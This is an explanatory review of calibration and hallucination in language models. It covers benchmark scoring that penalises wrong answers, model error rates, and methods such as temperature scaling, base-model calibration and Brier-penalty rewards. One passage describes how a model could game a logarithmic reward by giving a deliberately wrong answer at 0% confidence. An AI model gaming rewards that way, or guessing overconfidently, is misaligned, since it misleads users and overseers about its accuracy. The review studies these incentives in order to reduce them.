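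Overconfidence works against behavioural calibration. If a model judges its chance of being right to be 80% when it is really 60%, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 when it should abstain. It will then make false statements it could have avoided and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The kind of calibration that post-training tends to damage therefore helps a model avoid false statements.

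Several Indian entrance exams use negative marking, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and researchers had already penalised errors in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that developers of mainstream benchmarks should adopt the method. Without a stated threshold, there is generally no single best model, because a cautious model does better under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty.

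### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. In OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly, but it answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

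Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a larger and more recent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the firm reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

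The firm publishes accuracy along with either a net score or a hallucination rate, which is enough to calculate the share of wrong answers. The last column of the table shows how often a model was wrong when it answered, leaving aside partly correct answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | original | 54% | 40% | 43% |
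| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | original | 55% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-5.5 was right slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but wrong much more often, so Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20 against Gemini's 33. The two Gemini 3 models also differ mainly in how often they are wrong. If the newer one had abstained at random on another 18% of the questions, its accuracy would have dropped by about 10 points. Its accuracy instead rose by a point, so it must have abstained mostly where the older model was wrong, or else learned many new answers.

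A model's accuracy can improve even as it gives more wrong answers, as the two Fable models show. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions and had the highest accuracy the firm had measured. Its shares of right and wrong answers were each about 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's, so its net score stayed the same.

Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Fable gives about 9 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones. If each model kept its answers from this test, Fable would score higher at thresholds below about 0.35 and Carbon would score higher above that. Carbon's lead would be modest at the firm's threshold of 0.5 and very large at 0.9.

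The firm's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, not the share of all answers that are false. Fable 5.1's rate on the original questions was 73%, although only about a quarter of its answers were wrong. A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer almost all questions. This is probably how MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters, got the lowest rate in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

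These figures don't measure calibration, so they can't show whether the models that make fewer errors are more or less overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam does measure calibration error, using the confidence that models state. In mid-2025, according to Kalai and colleagues, most models had a calibration error above 70%, and none had a reported accuracy as high as 30%. Fable 5.1 now answers 59% of the questions correctly, but Artificial Analysis reported no calibration error alongside that score. As in the RLVR experiments, higher accuracy alone would reduce the calibration error, even if the model were no better at judging whether its answers were right.

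Kalai and colleagues also warn against treating that error as a measure of hallucination. A model that gives every answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right. So neither a better-calibrated model nor a worse-calibrated one is necessarily more truthful.

Other evidence suggests that answering accurately and recognizing likely errors are separate abilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, among several leading models, higher accuracy did not go with better confidence estimates. A trained model with 4 billion parameters matched much larger ones. The comparison measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which shows good ranking more directly than strict calibration. A small model may also have an easier task. For example, a model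 with no ability in Māori can refuse every question in that language, while a model with some ability has to judge each answer.

### What incentives leave unexplained

The proof shows which response earns the most points, but not that tests have caused models to guess. Grading affects a model only if developers train it with a similar reward, as they do in RLVR, or choose between versions by their scores. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but it includes no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and observed how its models changed.

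Grading also can't be the only cause. Supervised tuning involves no right-or-wrong score, yet Wu and colleagues changed how truthful their models were just by changing the claims in the tuning data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument but lists other causes of overconfidence, including preference training that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Leng and colleagues observed this kind of bias in reward models.

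A model must also be able to identify the claims it is likely to get wrong, and a new scoring rule doesn't supply that ability. Wu and colleagues tried to teach it in a second experiment. They left the tuning responses unchanged but added a note to each, listing the claims the untuned model had been uncertain about. The tuned models learned to write such notes and separated uncertain claims from certain ones with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%, where chance is 50%. But they reached only 50% to 55% when separating false claims from true ones. Even the best possible cutoff on the researchers' measure of uncertainty would have reached only 57% to 66% on that task. The measure itself is part of the problem, but a model can also be certain of a false claim.

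Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and divides responses into right, wrong and "I don't know". A person who isn't sure of a date might instead say "sometime in autumn", ask a question or leave out the detail. A long biography counts as an error whether it has one mistake or twenty, unless the grader checks each claim separately.

Adoption has begun, though not quite in the form proposed. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a widely reported Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that version 4.0 dropped three tests that grade only for correctness, including MMLU-Pro, and added AA-Omniscience. A developer can now lose points in a headline ranking when its model guesses badly. Google's error rates have fallen since Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as the incentive account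 would predict, but the timing alone can't show that the scoring caused the fall. The penalty in AA-Omniscience is also fixed at one point, so the test can't show whether a model would become more cautious at a higher threshold.

The firm's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey goes further by giving no credit to legal work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This gives a model a reason to leave out a doubtful detail that the task doesn't require. But when the task can't be completed without that detail, guessing is still the better strategy, because a submission with a false detail scores the same as no submission.

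## Restoring calibration without losing accuracy

If a method can repair a tuned model's calibration without making its answers worse, then good zero-shot performance doesn't require giving up calibration. Some proposed methods change only how a program reads the model's confidence, and others change the training.

### Rescaling the probabilities

The remedy that takes the least effort is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended for image classifiers in 2017. After training, a developer collects questions with known answers and finds the single temperature that minimizes the average loss on the correct options. The program then divides the model's scores by that temperature before reporting a confidence.

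Changing the temperature doesn't affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because the same option ranks first at every temperature. Suppose the four options have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The top option gets 83% at a temperature of 1 and 58% at a temperature of 2. If the model is right on 58% of such questions, it is overconfident at a temperature of 1 and calibrated at 2. A tuned model can therefore lose much of its overconfidence and keep all the accuracy it gained on multiple-choice questions.

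But temperature scaling can't add information that the probabilities lack. If a model gives its chosen option 99.9% on every question and splits the rest equally, rescaling lowers the 99.9% to the same number on every question.

Choosing the temperature requires labelled questions, which are expensive in fields such as medicine, and a temperature chosen for one task may not suit another. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answers on two tests with two options per question, but is right 80% of the time on one test and 60% on the other. Any single temperature changes the 95% to the same number on both tests, so at least one stays miscalibrated. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures to four preference-tuned models on a mixture of three question sets, then tested the models on ARC-Challenge. ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna and from 0.121 to 0.068 for a Tulu version of Llama 3.1,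 but only from 0.132 to 0.099 for Mistral and from 0.133 to 0.116 for Olmo 2.

Free-form answers have no fixed list of options to rescale. Rescaling the token scores during generation can change the text, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. A developer can instead leave the text unchanged and rescale one overall confidence score for each finished answer, which also requires labelled examples.

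### Taking confidence from the base model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature without labels. They pick the one that brings the tuned model's option probabilities closest to the base model's, because base models are usually well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. They use only the questions on which both models choose the same option.

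A two-option example shows why the temperature is fitted only on questions where the base and tuned models agree. Suppose the tuned model gives B the higher probability, but the base model gives it only 30%. No temperature can push the tuned model's probability for B below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 50%. Fitting on enough questions like this would make the tuned model underconfident. The base model's 30% is also a poor guide when the tuned model is more accurate.

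The table shows the ECE on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects with a separate temperature for each. The answers are the same in all three columns, so the accuracy is also the same.

| Model | Before | Matched to the base model | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

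The labels gave little advantage because each subject had few labelled questions. Each subject also has few test questions, so some of the remaining error is probably noise.

The base model used for calibration doesn't have to be the one the tuned model was built from. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o against the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, and GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The method takes only one number from the comparison, so Gemma can't have restored knowledge that GPT-4o had lost. GPT-4o's own probabilities must already have distinguished its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones, even though they were too high.

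Another of their experiments supports the same reading. It used three successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, taken after supervised tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. On MedMCQA, their ECEs were 0.149, 0.251 and 0.252, so DPO added a good deal of error and RLVR almost none. After rescaling, their Brier scores were 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. The later stages seem to have made the probabilities more extreme without making them less informative.

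Tan and colleagues extend the idea to free-form answers with BaseCal, which has two versions. In the first, the tuned model writes the answer, the base model reads the question and answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. The second version avoids running the full base model by training a single linear map from the tuned model's last internal state to the base model's for the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities. Neither version changes the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

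The next table gives the ECE for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Natural Questions and SQuAD are sets of factual questions.

| Question set | Own token probability | Stated confidence | Linear map | Base model | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
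| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first version takes its confidence from a different model, so it can't show on its own that the tuned model kept any information about confidence. The linear map is better evidence because it is fixed after training and takes only the tuned model's internal state as input, so any information it recovers about a particular answer must still be in that state. The map did nearly as well as the base model itself, which suggests that post-training mainly damages the step from internal state to reported confidence.

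Both versions left large errors on the harder factual questions. Averaging over tokens may be part of the cause. If the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 20% and the other three each have a probability near 100%, the average is about 80%, even though the model had only about a 20% chance of writing that name.

A temperature fitted to labelled data beat both versions of BaseCal in 11 of the 12 free-form comparisons across three models. On MMLU it did badly for two of the three models, leaving Qwen2.5 7B with an ECE of 0.23. Luo and colleagues' unlabelled method, which also uses a temperature, reached 0.07 on the same test, so the labelled fit can't have been good.

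### Asking the model

Many commercial chat models don't reveal their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five RLHF models to state their confidence instead. For comparison, they estimated each model's probabilities by asking every question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, since people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The table gives GPT-4's ECE.

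| Question set | Ten samples | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Across all five models and three question sets, asking a model for one guess and its confidence gave a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of 15 cases. Asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE than sampling in 14. The exceptions were all from Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. The tables don't include accuracy, which could differ between the methods because a model that lists four candidates may choose a different answer than it would if asked for only one.

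These results are from 2023, and later ones are mixed. On MMLU, Luo and colleagues found that asking models for their confidence in the same way gave a higher ECE than the unadjusted letter probabilities for three of four models, including 0.27 against 0.16 for Yi. Tan and colleagues found that stated confidence was better than token probabilities in 13 of 15 combinations of model and question set, but it was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.15 and 0.48. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which lowers ECE further.

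### Training for both goals

Label smoothing reduced overconfidence during supervised tuning with almost no change in accuracy. Preference training needs a different fix, because its reward model may give higher scores to confident wording.

Leng and colleagues proposed two variants of PPO to improve calibration. PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with confidence scores attached, so that it favors high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C keeps the old reward model but adjusts its output during training. Stating high confidence increases the reward if a response scores above the running average of recent rewards, and reduces it if the response scores below. Neither method requires the correct answers. In tests on six question sets with versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both lowered calibration error while accuracy stayed comparable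 to that of ordinary PPO. But both train the language model to base its stated confidence on the reward model's score for a response, which can be wrong.

Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tune the finished model on 3,000 exam questions with known answers. In the simpler version, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, the loss covers only the answer letter. The other version also includes the question text in the loss and adds a term that pulls the model's confidence towards its accuracy in each confidence bin. The table gives accuracy and ECE on new questions from the same three sets.

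| Model | Before | Loss on answers | Loss on questions and answers, with calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 62%, 0.195 | 64%, 0.024 | 83%, 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43%, 0.142 | 45%, 0.038 | 60%, 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62%, 0.156 | 66%, 0.054 | 85%, 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 63%, 0.201 | 65%, 0.065 | 83%, 0.098 |

The simpler version improved both accuracy and calibration in all four models. It also didn't undo the preference training. The Tulu model gave the preferred response of a pair the higher probability 73% of the time before and 75% afterwards. The second version improved accuracy much more than the first, but its ECE was higher, though still lower than the original model's.

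Xiao and colleagues explain this pattern by dividing models into two regimes. The boundary is the highest accuracy a model can have with an expected calibration error of zero. Models below it are in the calibratable regime, where they can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable. On this account, preference-tuned models usually start in the calibratable regime, and heavy fine-tuning moves them into the non-calibratable one.

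The boundary between the regimes follows from the definition and depends on which models are allowed. Like the hypothetical model B, a model that is right 83% of the time could keep its answers and reach an ECE of zero by giving each one 83% confidence. If changing confidence this way is allowed, no model lies in the second regime. The regimes therefore describe what a particular kind of training tends to reach, and don't prove that raising accuracy beyond some point must worsen calibration.

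The large gains in the last column also look specific to those question sets. On ARC-Challenge, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy, about 80% for both Tulu versions and 71% for both Olmo 2 versions, but the simpler one was better calibrated in every case. In an ablation, training on the question text without the calibration term raised accuracy to about 90%, but calibration was poor. Training on the calibration term alone brought ECE close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance.

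### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward in RLVR. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²,

which is the usual reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The penalty averages (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

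p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the second term is smallest when the reported confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so reporting p is optimal. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% and about 0.21 if it reports 99%. For an answer with a 40% chance, the expected reward is only 0.16 when the model reports 40%.

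Not every proper score can replace the Brier penalty. With the logarithmic score, an answer for which the model honestly reports 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report 0% confidence, which earns zero. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often be unsure. They also trained a separate classifier to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness alone. The table gives accuracy and the ECE of the confidence, both on HotpotQA and averaged over six other datasets.

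| Training | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus classifier | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |

The second row matches the scores of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer, since 37% of its answers were wrong and its AUROC was 0.50. On HotpotQA, the Brier penalty removed nearly all of that calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The base model was poorly calibrated here too, as base models often are when they state percentages.

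Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same reward with the squares expanded. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8% while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They also examined the model's internal state at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, the model gave high confidence for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards it more often gave low confidence for wrong ones, although its internal representations had changed little overall. They conclude that training sharpened an existing signal, which agrees with the evidence from BaseCal's linear map.

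### Separating the answer from the confidence

In March 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that the Brier reward and another earlier method had improved calibration but lowered accuracy. On the AIME 2024 problems, the model trained for correctness alone got 40.0% right and the one trained with the Brier reward got 32.8%.

A reward that combines correctness and calibration can reduce accuracy because GRPO gives every token in a response the same score. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, but seven state 90% confidence and the eighth states 10%. The seven each receive a reward of −0.81 and the eighth receives −0.01, which becomes a score of +2.65 after GRPO normalizes the rewards within the group. Training then makes the whole eighth response more likely, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

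Ma and colleagues score the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and separately score the confidence tokens for how close the stated number is to a target. In the example, the answer tokens would score zero because all eight answers were wrong. The target combines the response's own correctness with the success rate of its group, which varies less than a single right-or-wrong result. When they merged the two scores again, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

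The confidence score is also flawed because it uses absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper score. Suppose a model gets a set of questions right 70% of the time but can't tell which responses are right. If the target gives equal weight to the response's correctness and the 70% accuracy rate, it is 85% for a right response and 35% for a wrong one. The model minimizes the average absolute distance by always stating 85%. It would minimize the average squared distance by stating 70%, its actual accuracy.

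Fan and colleagues use squared distance, and they also change where the confidence comes from. They noticed that trained models state only a handful of different numbers, so right and wrong answers often share the same one. In their method, CREDO, the model ends its response with one of two reserved tokens, meaning high and low confidence. The confidence is

P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)),

which can take any value between 0 and 1. Because this is a smooth function of the model's weights, ordinary gradient training can adjust it directly, without sampling a number and rewarding it. When they kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, ECE on mathematics rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

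CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. It gives more weight to responses with unexpected outcomes, such as confident mistakes. Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* addresses the lack of variety in a model's stated confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model writes 50 responses to each training question. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. The model then learns to state these targets in a short stage of supervised tuning, which uses equal numbers of responses at each confidence level. The loss covers the confidence in every response but the reasoning only in correct ones, so the model learns to state lower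 confidence in wrong answers without learning to reproduce the reasoning behind them.

All three groups trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems and tested both the Brier reward and the separate rewards. The table gives accuracy and ECE on each group's own mathematics tests. The last column gives results for CREDO in the second row and for the Brier reward after the extra supervised stage in the third.

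| Study | Correctness only | Brier reward | Separate rewards | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 | (separate rewards) |
| Fan and colleagues, one run | 71.7%, 0.17 | 68.2%, 0.17 | 71.5%, 0.22 | 75.3%, 0.09 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 | 67.2%, 0.09 |

The Brier reward does not always reduce accuracy. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 0.9 points lower in the first study, 3.5 points lower in the second and 1.2 points higher in the third. In the study that reported the trade-off, the loss came entirely from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each, and the Brier reward did better on the other three tests. The 57.4% figure is for a model that had to state its confidence. The same method scored 60.4% without that request, so some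 of the apparent loss may come from the prompt. The evidence for a real loss is stronger in programming, where average accuracy fell by about three points in both studies that tested it.

The later methods mostly avoid losing accuracy. In all three studies, separate rewards either raised accuracy or kept it within about half a point of the correctness-only model. However, they improved calibration in only two, and in the tests by Fan and colleagues their ECE was higher than with no calibration training. In each study, the authors' own method did best on both measures, so independent tests of the two newest methods would be valuable.

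A simpler kind of separation also worked well. Fan and colleagues trained a model with GRPO for correctness alone and added a small separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right. The model reached 70.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.11 on mathematics. Damani and colleagues' classifier works on the same principle. If the confidence comes from a component that doesn't influence the answers, calibrating it can't make them worse.

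### Whether the repair carries over to new tasks

Restored calibration is less useful if it holds only on the kind of question the model was trained on. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a model trained on HotpotQA with a Brier reward had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset but 0.21 on six others. The higher figure was still about half the base model's error, and accuracy was three points higher than the base model's. Adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning on mathematics gave the best calibration of all their methods, but accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply.

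The supervised stage in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* didn't have this side effect. The team trained the models on mathematics, then tested them on eight sets of factual, reading and reasoning questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Reward for correctness | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| Brier reward | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| Supervised stage, then Brier reward | 45.7% | 0.18 |

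Rewarding correctness on mathematics made the model slightly less accurate and more overconfident on other tasks. The last method brought accuracy back to its starting level and removed more than half of the original calibration error, though an ECE of 0.18 is still large.

Fan and colleagues trained models on programming and tested them on mathematics. The ECE was 0.34 with a reward for correctness alone, 0.17 with the Brier reward and 0.12 with CREDO. In this test, the Brier reward reduced accuracy to 51.5%, compared with 56.4% for the correctness reward.

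Fine-tuning on exam questions transferred better, perhaps because the new questions had the same lettered format. On ARC-Challenge, all four models trained with the simpler method of Xiao and colleagues had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07, and their accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points. Olmo 2's ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.023, although a fitted temperature had barely helped it on that test.

Transfer is weaker in reinforcement learning partly because a model can learn a suitable average confidence for its training problems without learning to recognise hard ones. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B was 39 percentage points less accurate on MinervaMath, a set of difficult science and mathematics problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

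Guo, Gu and colleagues instead trained a model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, so that a program could look up the missing fact before the model answered. Across six factual question sets, the share of wrong responses that contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but only 59% of responses had a proper answer line before training, compared with nearly all afterwards. If responses without one counted as wrong, about 30% of the completed answers were right before training and 29% after, so the gain in accuracy came from finishing more answers in the required form.
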